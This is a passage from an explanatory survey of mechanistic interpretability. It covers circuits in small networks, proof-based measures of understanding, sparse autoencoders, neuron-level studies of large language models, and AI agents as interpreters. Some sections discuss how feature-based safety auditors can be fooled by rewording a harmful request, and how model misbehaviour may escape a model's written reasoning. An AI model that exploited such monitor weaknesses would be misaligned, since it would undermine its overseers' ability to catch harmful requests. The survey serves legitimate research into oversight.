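The network then compares the result with the angle of every possible answer from 0 to 112, and scores each answer by the cosine of the difference. The angle for 17 is also 38.2 degrees, so 17 gets the maximum score of 1. But the angle for 25 is 35.0 degrees, so 25 scores 0.998, and a little noise could put it ahead. The network avoids this by repeating the calculation with four other step sizes, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn, and adding up the scores. If all five step sizes count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores only about 1.4.

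Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. Removing any one of the five step sizes from its output made the network clearly worse, while removing everything else reduced its loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in its main layer with simple formulas based on the explanation. The loss rose by only 3%, and the accuracy didn't change. This is strong evidence for the explanation, though the formulas don't cover the other 79 neurons. The analysis also took a lot of manual work.

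Children are not taught to add this way, but anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow the method, so it is not beyond human concepts.

A compact explanation of one network may not fit another. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), researchers found that different training settings can produce quite different methods of modular addition.

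Researchers can also miss a compact explanation by looking at a network in the wrong way. Earlier work had concluded that networks trained to multiply on a 113-hour clock use every possible step size, with no simple pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found one after reordering the numbers. Each number from 1 to 112 is the remainder left when some power of 3 is divided by 113, so people can multiply two of these numbers by adding exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which leaves a remainder of 17.

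With the numbers in their usual order, none of the network's 512 neurons responded mainly to one step size. When Nguyen sorted the numbers by exponent, 496 neurons did. The network was adding exponents on a circle. Nguyen found the same method in about 80% of networks trained from different random starting weights.

This is a good reason not to treat a failed search as evidence that a network has no compact explanation. But Nguyen knew which order to try because mathematicians already understood modular multiplication, and nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a joke funny or an argument persuasive.

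### Two explanations of the same kind of network

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. Two teams trained networks of the same design to work out that single shuffle, and came to different conclusions about how the networks did it.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, a grid of numbers that describes a movement in space such as a rotation. Multiplying the matrices for two shuffles gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. Under their proposal, the network then picks the answer whose matrix matches this product. This extends the circle method, because turning around a circle is a simple rotation. In the network they studied most closely, two kinds of matrix accounted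 for 84.8% of the variation in its output.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, apart from a trivial case in which each matrix is a single number. They proposed that its neurons check where individual cards end up. For example, one neuron might check whether two shuffles together move the top card to the bottom. It gives the first shuffle a number based on where that shuffle sends the top card, and the second a number based on which position that shuffle sends to the bottom. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the top card ends up at the bottom. Five cards and five positions make 25 such checks, enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

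Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. If only the total matters, reversing the sign of both numbers should not hurt accuracy, but reversing only one should ruin it. Accuracy stayed at 100% when both signs were reversed and fell to 0% when only one was. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their own explanation equally well.

Two careful teams disagreed about a network with a single hidden layer, trained on a task that mathematicians understand completely. Stander and colleagues concluded that it is "incredibly difficult" to do this research and be confident in the results. To settle the dispute, researchers needed a way to measure how much of a network an explanation accounts for.

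### Measuring understanding with proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured this by turning explanations into proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and the transformers were right 99.92% of the time on average. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as they would give the number one below it, then copy the number that gets the most attention.

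In this setting, a proof is a calculation that guarantees a network is right on at least a certain share of all inputs. The simplest method is to run the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. Someone who understands the network can take shortcuts. For example, because the order of the four numbers hardly matters, they can check only sequences with at most three different numbers and cover the rest with a general argument.

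Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, which differ in how much of the explanation they use. Three of them show the trade-off:

| Proof strategy | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the network's main parts separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how those parts work | About 2 million | 70.2% |

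The figure in the last row is low because the explanation behind the proof doesn't fully match the network, not because the network makes more mistakes.

To measure understanding, Gross and colleagues counted how many independent quantities each proof had to treat as unexplained. Shorter proofs left fewer of them. They also found some evidence that, for a given length, a more faithful explanation gave a better guarantee. These results support the idea that understanding is a kind of compression, but the compression has to preserve what the network does, because a very short proof that the network is at least 0% accurate is valid but explains nothing.

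The main difficulty was noise, because a trained network's weights never match an explanation exactly and a proof has to allow for the worst effect those differences could have. The Alignment Research Center wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy. A weak guarantee can therefore result from a strict method as well as from poor understanding.

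Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied this method to the card-shuffling dispute. They trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. When they turned Stander and colleagues' explanation into a proof, the lower bound it gave on accuracy was 0% for every network. Chughtai and colleagues' explanation didn't produce a useful bound either, because it left the step that multiplies the matrices as a black box.

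Wu and colleagues then found a pattern both teams had missed. The networks use matrices, but each matrix only rearranges a small, fixed set of points. For five cards, the set can be five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron works with a pair of these points. This explains why Chughtai and colleagues saw matrices and Stander and colleagues saw neurons that track individual cards.

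The new explanation also shows why networks learn one family of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another, even though the matrices are the same size. The more common family needs a set of only five points, and so at least 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and at least 10² = 100 neurons.

Used as a proof, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. For roughly half the networks it gave no guarantee, even though those networks were almost always right. Wu and colleagues found that many of them differed from the explanation in specific ways, such as leaving out some pairs of points. They say they understand only about half the networks.

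Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network that they knew couldn't work in the proposed way, and the results still supported that explanation. This weakens the earlier evidence and shows that an explanation can pass a set of well-designed experiments and still be wrong. However, a guarantee of 0% doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because someone might find a better way to turn it into a proof.

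### When several explanations fit

The card-shuffling dispute ended with a better explanation that covered both earlier ones, but other disputes may not end that way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", outputting 1 if exactly one of its two inputs was 1.

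They found 85 different circuits within this network that gave the right answer every time. They also tested two algorithms the network might be using. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. To test an algorithm, they picked neurons that might hold one of its intermediate results, replaced their activations with those from another input, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways in total to match them to parts of the network.

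Whether this counts as opacity depends on what someone wants to know about the network. Either algorithm is enough to predict its output. But whether the network computes "at least one input is 1" as an intermediate step depends on which algorithm it uses. A stricter test might settle that, in which case the only obstacle is a lack of good tests. The network's activations may also fit both descriptions, with neither being the real one. In that case there is no hidden fact to discover, so it would be misleading to call the network opaque.

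Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept any explanation that lets them predict and control a network, or could adopt stricter criteria. The first option is reasonable for "exclusive or", where they could test every case. It is riskier for a network with untested inputs, because two explanations that agree on the tested inputs might predict different outputs for a new one.

People who can't look inside a network face a stricter limit. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) built two small networks with random noise that, for any given input, have the same probability of producing each output. The units in one network feed signals back to each other, while signals in the other only move forward. Which network is which is unknowable in principle to someone who can only test inputs and outputs, however many tests they run. With a recording of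 just one internal unit, about 17 trials are enough on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is. Access to a network's internals can therefore matter far more than computing power.

Ordinary training also produces different mechanisms for the same behaviour. He and colleagues trained 30 networks to read a series of ones and zeros and keep track of whether the number of ones so far was odd. All 30 were right every time. But the smallest group that reliably carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one. In ten networks, the size of this group also changed during training while accuracy stayed the same.

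Explaining every network from scratch would be endless work. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two networks use the same method without knowing what the method is. The algorithm makes variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour. It then checks whether a network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. If they are not, the two networks probably use the same method.

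Sun and Toneva tried this on 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They knew which method each transformer used because they had designed six methods and made 100 transformers for each. Four of the methods sort the list, and the other two count. Networks with the same method got high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks.

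If the test also works on large models, researchers could explain a small model and apply the explanation to a larger one. Sun and Toneva report an early success of this kind with language models on one narrow task. However, researchers have to tell the algorithm which parts of a network it can safely change, and for the language models this information came from circuits that other researchers had found. So the test can reduce the work of explaining many networks, but researchers still have to do much of that work first.

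### Training networks to be easier to explain

Developers can also train networks in ways that make a compact explanation more likely. Nanda and colleagues trained their network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Without this or a similar penalty, their networks memorised the training pairs and never learned the circle method.

OpenAI's models with mostly zero weights, which contained the small circuit for closing quotation marks, take this idea much further. In a model of a given size, forcing more weights to be zero makes the circuits simpler but the model less capable. OpenAI found that a larger model improves this trade-off, so developers can get both simpler circuits and a more capable model by adding neurons. Current chips run such networks inefficiently, though, and such a model takes far more computation to train and use than an ordinary model of similar ability.

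These models are good evidence that a network can handle real text, at least at a modest level, and still have parts that people understand. They are weaker evidence about ordinary models, because OpenAI prevented the dense connections that make such models hard to understand. Whether developers could afford to build their most capable models this way is a separate question.

### Unexplained networks with a few hundred weights

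The best evidence that small networks can be hard to explain comes from *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. The Alignment Research Center published it in 2026. One family of these networks learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights. It reads two numbers and has to pick the second-largest, which is the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. ARC's researchers predicted this error rate from the weights alone by dividing the possible inputs into a few regions and working out what the network does in each. They could also set the weights by hand so that the network made no mistakes. They think they more or less understand the next network too, which has 32 weights, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. But the number of regions grows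 exponentially with the length of the list, so they had to use approximate symmetries in the weights to avoid checking every region.

Researchers don't fully understand a network with 432 weights that takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. A person could read all its weights in about seven minutes and describe its task in one sentence.

ARC has explained part of the network. Two of its 16 neurons keep track of the largest number so far. If the list starts with 3 and 7, one neuron then holds 3, the previous maximum, and the other holds 4, the amount by which 7 exceeds it. When the next number, 5, arrives, the first neuron adds the two values to get 7. The second subtracts 7 from 5 and outputs zero because the result is negative. Three more neurons build on these two. One holds the amount by which the largest number so far exceeds the latest number. The other two make the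 same comparison, but each leaves out one particular earlier number when finding the largest.

The other 11 neurons are mostly too densely connected to explain in this way. ARC's researchers used the idea of leaving out one number to design their own network, which is right 99% of the time. But they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in their design, so their design didn't show how the trained network does the task.

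ARC has a demanding standard for "full understanding". An explanation must predict how often the network is right and leave no more surprise, in ARC's sense, than the amount of selection that went into training the network. Many researchers would be satisfied with less. ARC also has an easier standard, which is to estimate the accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, but it hasn't met that standard for this network either. ARC says it would consider meeting the easier standard a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection.

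The 432-weight network is small enough to trace, but nobody knows whether it has a short explanation. One may exist that hasn't been found yet, as was the case for the multiplication network until Nguyen reordered the numbers. Or the last 11 neurons may be a collection of compromises that happen to work, with no description much shorter than the weights themselves. Even then, a complete description would fit on one page, so the lack of a compact explanation would matter much less than it would for a language model.

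ARC argues that language models can easily do these tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model fully should be able to understand these networks first. This is a fair challenge to the goal of full understanding, but less so to more modest goals. For example, OpenAI's researchers could explain how a model closes quotation marks without explaining the rest of the model.

Some small networks may also be harder to explain than larger ones. ARC's own design uses 22 neurons, while the trained network has only 16 and may have to use each for several purposes. A network with more neurons could keep those purposes separate.

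## Measurements on large language models

Large language models have hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. A model that has learned from much of the internet needs more concepts than it has neurons, so for years most researchers thought that each neuron had to serve several purposes, as may happen in the Alignment Research Center's 16-neuron network.

### Why neurons seemed to mix concepts

*Superposition* is the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation across many neurons and letting the patterns overlap. Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Suppose their activations can be negative, and they have to represent three features:

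| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Legal language | 1 | 0 |
| Hebrew text | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| DNA sequences | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a graph, these patterns are three arrows 120 degrees apart. To test for legal language, a later neuron multiplies each activation by the matching number in the first row and adds up the results. Legal language scores 1. Hebrew and DNA each score −0.5, which the neuron changes to zero, as is usual for negative totals. The network can therefore recover three features from two neurons if the features rarely occur together. In a legal document written in Hebrew, legal language and Hebrew each score 0.5 instead of 1.

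Someone watching only the first neuron sees its activation rise for legal language and fall for both Hebrew and DNA, which are unrelated. Researchers call such a neuron *polysemantic*.

Larger networks have much more room for this. GPT-2 keeps a running list of 768 numbers for each word fragment, and two random patterns of 768 numbers overlap by about 4%, compared with 50% in the example. A list of that size could hold thousands of features with little interference, as long as few were active at once.

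Early measurements seemed to support the claim that AI is opaque. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. Its researchers studied a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons and scored neurons from 0 to 14. According to Cammarata, the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI used one language model to describe another's neurons, and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

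### Reading a replacement instead

If concepts are spread over overlapping patterns, a researcher has to separate the patterns before reading anything. The standard tool for this is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. If h is the list of activations at some point in the model, the autoencoder computes

$$f=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}\,h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,f+b_{\text{dec}}$$

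The long list f contains the features, and ĥ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of h. The function φ sets most entries of f to zero. The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct h accurately while using few features. In the example with two neurons, a good autoencoder would turn the activations (−0.5, 0.87) into the list (0, 1, 0), which means that only the Hebrew feature is active.

Anthropic's autoencoder split the 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for legal language, Hebrew text and DNA sequences. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers were using the method on models with billions of parameters by mid-2024. Nobody can label so many features by hand, so a language model usually reads the passages that activate each feature and writes a short description.

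An autoencoder shows what a model represents at one point in its computation, but not how the model computed it. A *transcoder* is a similar network that predicts the output of one of the model's blocks of neurons from the block's input. Replacing the block with a transcoder lets researchers trace how features in one layer produce features in the next.

Anthropic's researchers used transcoders to draw *attribution graphs*, which show the features active on a single prompt and how strongly each one influenced the others and the model's answer. They used these graphs to find the two paths that Claude uses to add 36 and 59. In 2025 they reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The other prompts may still have explanations, because the graphs leave out part of the computation. For example, they don't explain why the model paid attention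 to one word and not another.

### How much the replacements leave out

Researchers can test what an autoencoder misses by putting ĥ back into the model in place of h and measuring how much worse the model predicts text. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that the rise in loss, which often looks small, is worse than it appears because a model's loss gets harder to lower the lower it already is. A rise from 1.5 to 2.0 is therefore much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer usually reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power, and tracing a circuit requires inserting autoencoders at several layers.

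Autoencoders have improved since then, so the size of the loss is out of date, but the reasoning still holds. An autoencoder could miss half or even 90% of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit, if the missing features matter only occasionally. For example, a feature for a rare disease hardly affects the average prediction, even though a doctor would ask about it.

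Researchers can correct the replacement model on a particular prompt by adding in the differences between its values and the original model's. Its output then matches the original's exactly, but the correction is a list of unexplained numbers.

The features depend on the autoencoder as well as on the model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) cites work in which autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. It also cites work in which researchers trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing. The automatic labels for those features scored about as well as labels for trained models, so a good score doesn't show that a label describes something the model has learned.

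### What a synonym changes

In September 2026 Ladner and Althoff tested whether explanations stay the same when the wording changes. They imagine a safety auditor who reads the active features to decide whether to block a request. For a sentence about cultivating a pathogen, the strongest features concern microbes, so the auditor blocks it. After a slight rewording, the strongest features concern workplace culture, and the auditor lets the request through.

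The test covered five families of small open models: GPT-2, Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and a version of Qwen. It replaced one word of a sentence with a synonym, replaced all the main words, or had a language model rephrase the whole sentence. It then compared the 20 strongest features before and after the change using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If 15 of the 20 stay the same, the index is 15/25, or 0.6.

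After one word was swapped for a synonym, the average index across a model's layers ranged from 0.37 to 0.79, depending on the model and the type of replacement network. This means roughly 11 to 18 of the 20 features remained. In the worst layer of GPT-2, only eight or nine did. When the whole sentence changed, the average fell to between 0.13 and 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 features.

According to the paper's abstract, minor changes "flip the dominant IRN features" (an IRN is a replacement network, such as an autoencoder). This is too strong as a general description of substituting one synonym, since on average more than half the features stayed in every case. But an auditor may look at only the top few features, and rewordings that Ladner and Althoff did not try could change more features.

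To get a guarantee, they used a verifier, as Hadad and colleagues did for circuits. They drew a region around a sentence's activations at a given layer, meant to cover its rewordings, and calculated a limit on how far the replacement could differ from the model anywhere in that region. In GPT-2 this limit was large, and it grew in later layers. Retraining one of GPT-2's autoencoders to allow for the whole region reduced the limit by about 90%. It also reduced the number of active features by 81%, which makes the autoencoder easier to interpret.

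Even after retraining, only 2 to 3 of the top 20 features were proven to stay on the list throughout the region. This number is a minimum, because other features may survive every rewording without the verifier being able to prove it. The result comes from a single layer of a small, old model, and the regions are still too small to link the proofs for separate layers into a proof about the whole model.

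Ladner and Althoff caution that the underlying model is fragile too. Its next-word prediction changed after 21% of the single-synonym swaps, and if the model computes something different, a faithful explanation should also change. Synonyms are also rarely exact. "Culture" and "civilisation" can replace each other in a sentence about ancient Rome but not in one about yoghurt. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how much of the change comes from the replacement model, but it does show that an auditor can't assume that a list of features for one sentence applies to a paraphrase.

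### The case for reading neurons directly

These problems all come from reading a replacement for the model, and would matter less if researchers could read the model itself. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as an autoencoder's features, and traced circuits through the neurons directly. A wider argument began in October 2026, when Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

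Cammarata, who worked with Olah on the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, now thinks they misread it. According to an October 2026 report in MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in network design, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in the new version.

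The superposition hypothesis predicts that a network with too few neurons for its concepts will represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found instead that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

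Cammarata's main evidence on language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the audit counted each sign, or *pole*, separately. About 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many poles that appeared to mix functions made sense given how they had developed. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

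The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and an auditor could count these as the same job or as different ones. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough indication. The difference between 1.7% in 2023 and 90% in 2026 also does not measure progress, because the models, the tools and the standard all changed.

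*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, gives firmer numbers for one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this *mixture-of-experts* model, a router sends each word fragment to a few specialised groups of neurons, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so its performance depends mostly on the few neurons that fire strongly.

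They also tested the short descriptions of neurons in other ways, after showing that a model could use them to tell whether a neuron would fire on random text. In one test, they removed a neuron and had a model estimate its activations from the description alone. Substituting these estimates for the neuron's activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage, although only for strong activations. In another, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion word fragments. This is impressive evidence for the descriptions, because one that merely sounded right would be unlikely to produce such text. Tigges and colleagues still found some neurons that mix unrelated concepts.

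Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged only by what activates it, but in both cases it adds "John" to the output. This is why they could find unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, when earlier researchers found mixtures to be widespread.

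They also answered two other objections to reading neurons. A neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, so researchers don't have to work out a new set of meanings for each layer. Researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

### Objections, and a count across 23 models

Several researchers thought the enthusiasm had gone too far, according to the summary of the MIT Technology Review report in *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work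 interesting but didn't think it should change the overall view of interpretability much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that the role of combinations of neurons was still an open question.

The first two comments came before the companion paper, which makes it harder to call the idea a hunch. But that paper measured how few neurons a model needs in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, it allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted how many neurons had to stay on for each word fragment.

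Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. The same happened in all four families of *dense* models, which have no router and use all their neurons for every word fragment:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per word fragment | Increase |
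|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Someone who spent one second on each of the 286,000 neurons would need more than three days to trace a single word fragment, and a paragraph has a hundred or more fragments. These models are therefore still too large to trace by hand, even with a perfect label for every neuron. But the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of parameters in every model family, and the work is growing far more slowly than a search that doubles with each extra neuron.

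inneratom-ai also questioned how Tigges and colleagues had counted. The Qwen model has one expert that is always on, and they had left it alone. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%, or to 12% with a more efficient way of choosing them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the text for them. inneratom-ai hasn't checked whether that is true of the Qwen model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which word fragment comes in.

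Bushnaq's point about loss applies to both studies. A 2.9% rise in loss is small, but a capable model may have needed a lot of extra training to lower its loss by that much, and some of the capabilities it no longer has could be rare and important.

The choice of test text also matters. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that people wanted interpretability so they could anticipate surprising behaviour. The test should therefore include unusual text, such as gibberish, prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself. An explanation should also predict the model's behaviour better than someone could by just reading the prompt. Labels that work on ordinary text haven't yet met this reasonable standard.

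### A label for every part

The claim that 90% of neuron poles have one main job and Hilton's claim that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a model's workings can both be true, because they are about different things. The 90% is the share of parts that have a recognisable role. Hilton's figure is about how much researchers understand of the way the parts together produce the model's behaviour. There is no agreed unit for that understanding, so his figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it could be roughly right even if every neuron had an accurate label.

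Suppose a journalist asks why a company with 5,000 employees closed a factory, and the company hands over a list of everyone's job title. The list may be accurate, and it is useful because it helps the journalist decide whom to ask, but it doesn't contain the reason for the closure.

Labelling a neuron as one that adds "John" doesn't explain why the model named John in a particular answer. A researcher also has to know which other neurons activated this one, which neurons supported a different name, and why the model didn't give that name instead. Tigges and colleagues go further than labelling by tracing which neurons drive a given neuron and which ones use its output, but this is still far from explaining a whole answer.

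Small errors in neuron labels can also add up. If an answer depends on 500 neurons, and each label independently has a 99% chance of being right for a given prompt, the chance that all 500 are right is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. An explanation can often be sound despite a few wrong labels, so the chance of a sound explanation may be higher. Still, researchers can infer little about accuracy on whole answers from accuracy on single neurons, so they have to measure it separately.

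A complete set of labels would also not be a compact explanation. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons of this kind. At ten words each, their labels would total about 13 million words, more than 20 times the length of *War and Peace*, and would not describe the connections between neurons. The labels would be far shorter than a list of the model's 27 billion parameters, but they alone wouldn't be enough to rebuild the model. Whether an explanation can be both short and faithful is an open question for large models, as it is for the 432-weight network.

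The neuron studies weaken one argument for pessimism. The argument was that superposition packs concepts together arbitrarily, so researchers would have to undo the packing before they could start, and no one knew how to do that without losing part of the model. If neurons mostly have roles that people can describe, researchers can start with the model as it is, though most of the work remains to be done.

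Two of the largest interpretability teams have stopped making complete explanation their main goal. In December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* described a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026, covering the previous year. Lindsey's main reasons are urgent needs, such as finding out why models have misbehaved and catching problems that no longer appear in a model's written reasoning. These decisions are evidence that full explanation is laborious and slow, but not that it is impossible, since neither team needed to believe that to change course.

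### When AI agents do the reading

People have so far done much of the work of interpreting language models, but AI agents are taking it over. By 2024, software had written descriptions of all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On automated measures of quality, these descriptions scored slightly better than a sample written by people, 0.61 against 0.55. The agents in Tigges and colleagues' study also ran experiments on a neuron before describing it.

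People can now do this kind of research without much training in it. *J-space, open models* describes six experiments that extend one of Anthropic's studies to open models. Elie, the author, supplied some of the ideas, and an AI model suggested others, ran the experiments almost on its own and wrote most of the article. Elie admits to not being an expert in the field and says lack of time would have prevented the experiments without the model's help.

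A network too large for a person to trace may still be within reach of many AI agents working in parallel. If an agent needs ten minutes to investigate a neuron, one agent would take about 25 years to cover the 1.3 million neurons of the largest Gemma 3 model. A thousand agents could finish in just over nine days, which a company could pay for. Tracing connections would take much longer than labelling neurons, but agents can share that work too. They help much less with search hardness. If each extra neuron doubles the work, a thousand agents can examine only about ten more neurons than one agent can in the same time.

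The agents' output is too long for anyone to read, so a person has to decide whether to believe a summary, possibly a summary of summaries. A summary can omit something important. For example, an earlier automated description of what activates the John neuron didn't mention John, which turned out to be the one thing the neuron's uses had in common. A reader couldn't have noticed the omission from the description alone.

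Some checks don't require trust in the agent that wrote the description. If a description predicts when a neuron fires, anyone can run the network to test the prediction. But language models often judge the descriptions too, and the labels for networks with random weights show that an automatic score can be good even when there is nothing to explain. A person can also check a random sample. If 300 descriptions sampled from 1.3 million are all right, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is no more than about 1%, which still allows about 13,000 wrong descriptions. A sample that small would probably miss a handful of neurons that mattered only in rare and dangerous situations.

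An explanation of a model's whole answer is even harder to check. A claim about one neuron implies a prediction that a computer can test thousands of times. Testing a claim that the model recommended a drug because of the patient's age, and not because of a brand name in the prompt, requires experiments designed for that claim, and someone has to judge whether they were the right ones. If agents design the experiments too, anyone who relies on the agents needs evidence that they design experiments reliably, as Durán and Formanek would require evidence that a simulation is reliable.

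Teller's reasoning about the four colour theorem implies that a laboratory has traced a network if its AI agents have traced it. But Appel and Haken wrote the rule that their computer followed, whereas nobody wrote the rule that an AI agent uses to decide what a neuron does. The agent is itself a large neural network, and its users can't explain its judgements any better than they could explain the network they asked it to trace.

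## Studies of whether people can learn a network's concepts

Even a reliable AI agent couldn't explain a network to people if the explanation depended on concepts that nobody could learn. Some writers expect this, including Yampolskiy, who has argued that advanced AI systems will make some decisions whose true explanations people cannot comprehend. This is the strongest claim about opacity and the one with the least direct evidence for or against it.

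### What would make a concept alien

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the problem using sets. Let C_M be the concepts that a machine understands and C_H the concepts that a person understands. Some machine concepts outside C_H may become understandable with effort, translation or a good explanation. *Alien concepts*, C_A, are the ones that never do:

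$$C_A \subset (C_M \setminus C_H)$$

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts both as untranslatable into human terms and as incomprehensible to humans, but people can learn some concepts that they can't translate into terms they already have. A physicist in 1900 had no words for electron spin, which is not the spinning of a tiny ball, yet physics students now learn the concept through mathematics, experiments and practice.

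The *strong principle of explanatory optimism* is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak principle is that people can understand most of it. Both assume that people have plenty of time, memory aids and other tools.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they prove neither principle. They also leave the complexity class undefined, which makes the strong principle hard to refute, because a defender could say that any machine people failed to understand belonged to a different class. The weak principle would be easier to test once researchers agreed how to measure "most", but it could be true even if the remaining behaviour was what people most wanted to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that interpretability research would face insurmountable obstacles if the weak principle were false,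 which is a reason to test the principle but not evidence that it is true.

### Two arguments about the limits of human minds

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if it has no way of forming a concept of that property. Monkeys can't understand electrons, and McGinn saw no reason to think humans were exempt from such limits. His main example was the link between the brain and consciousness. People know about consciousness through introspection and about brains through the senses, and he argued that neither could give them a concept of what connects the two.

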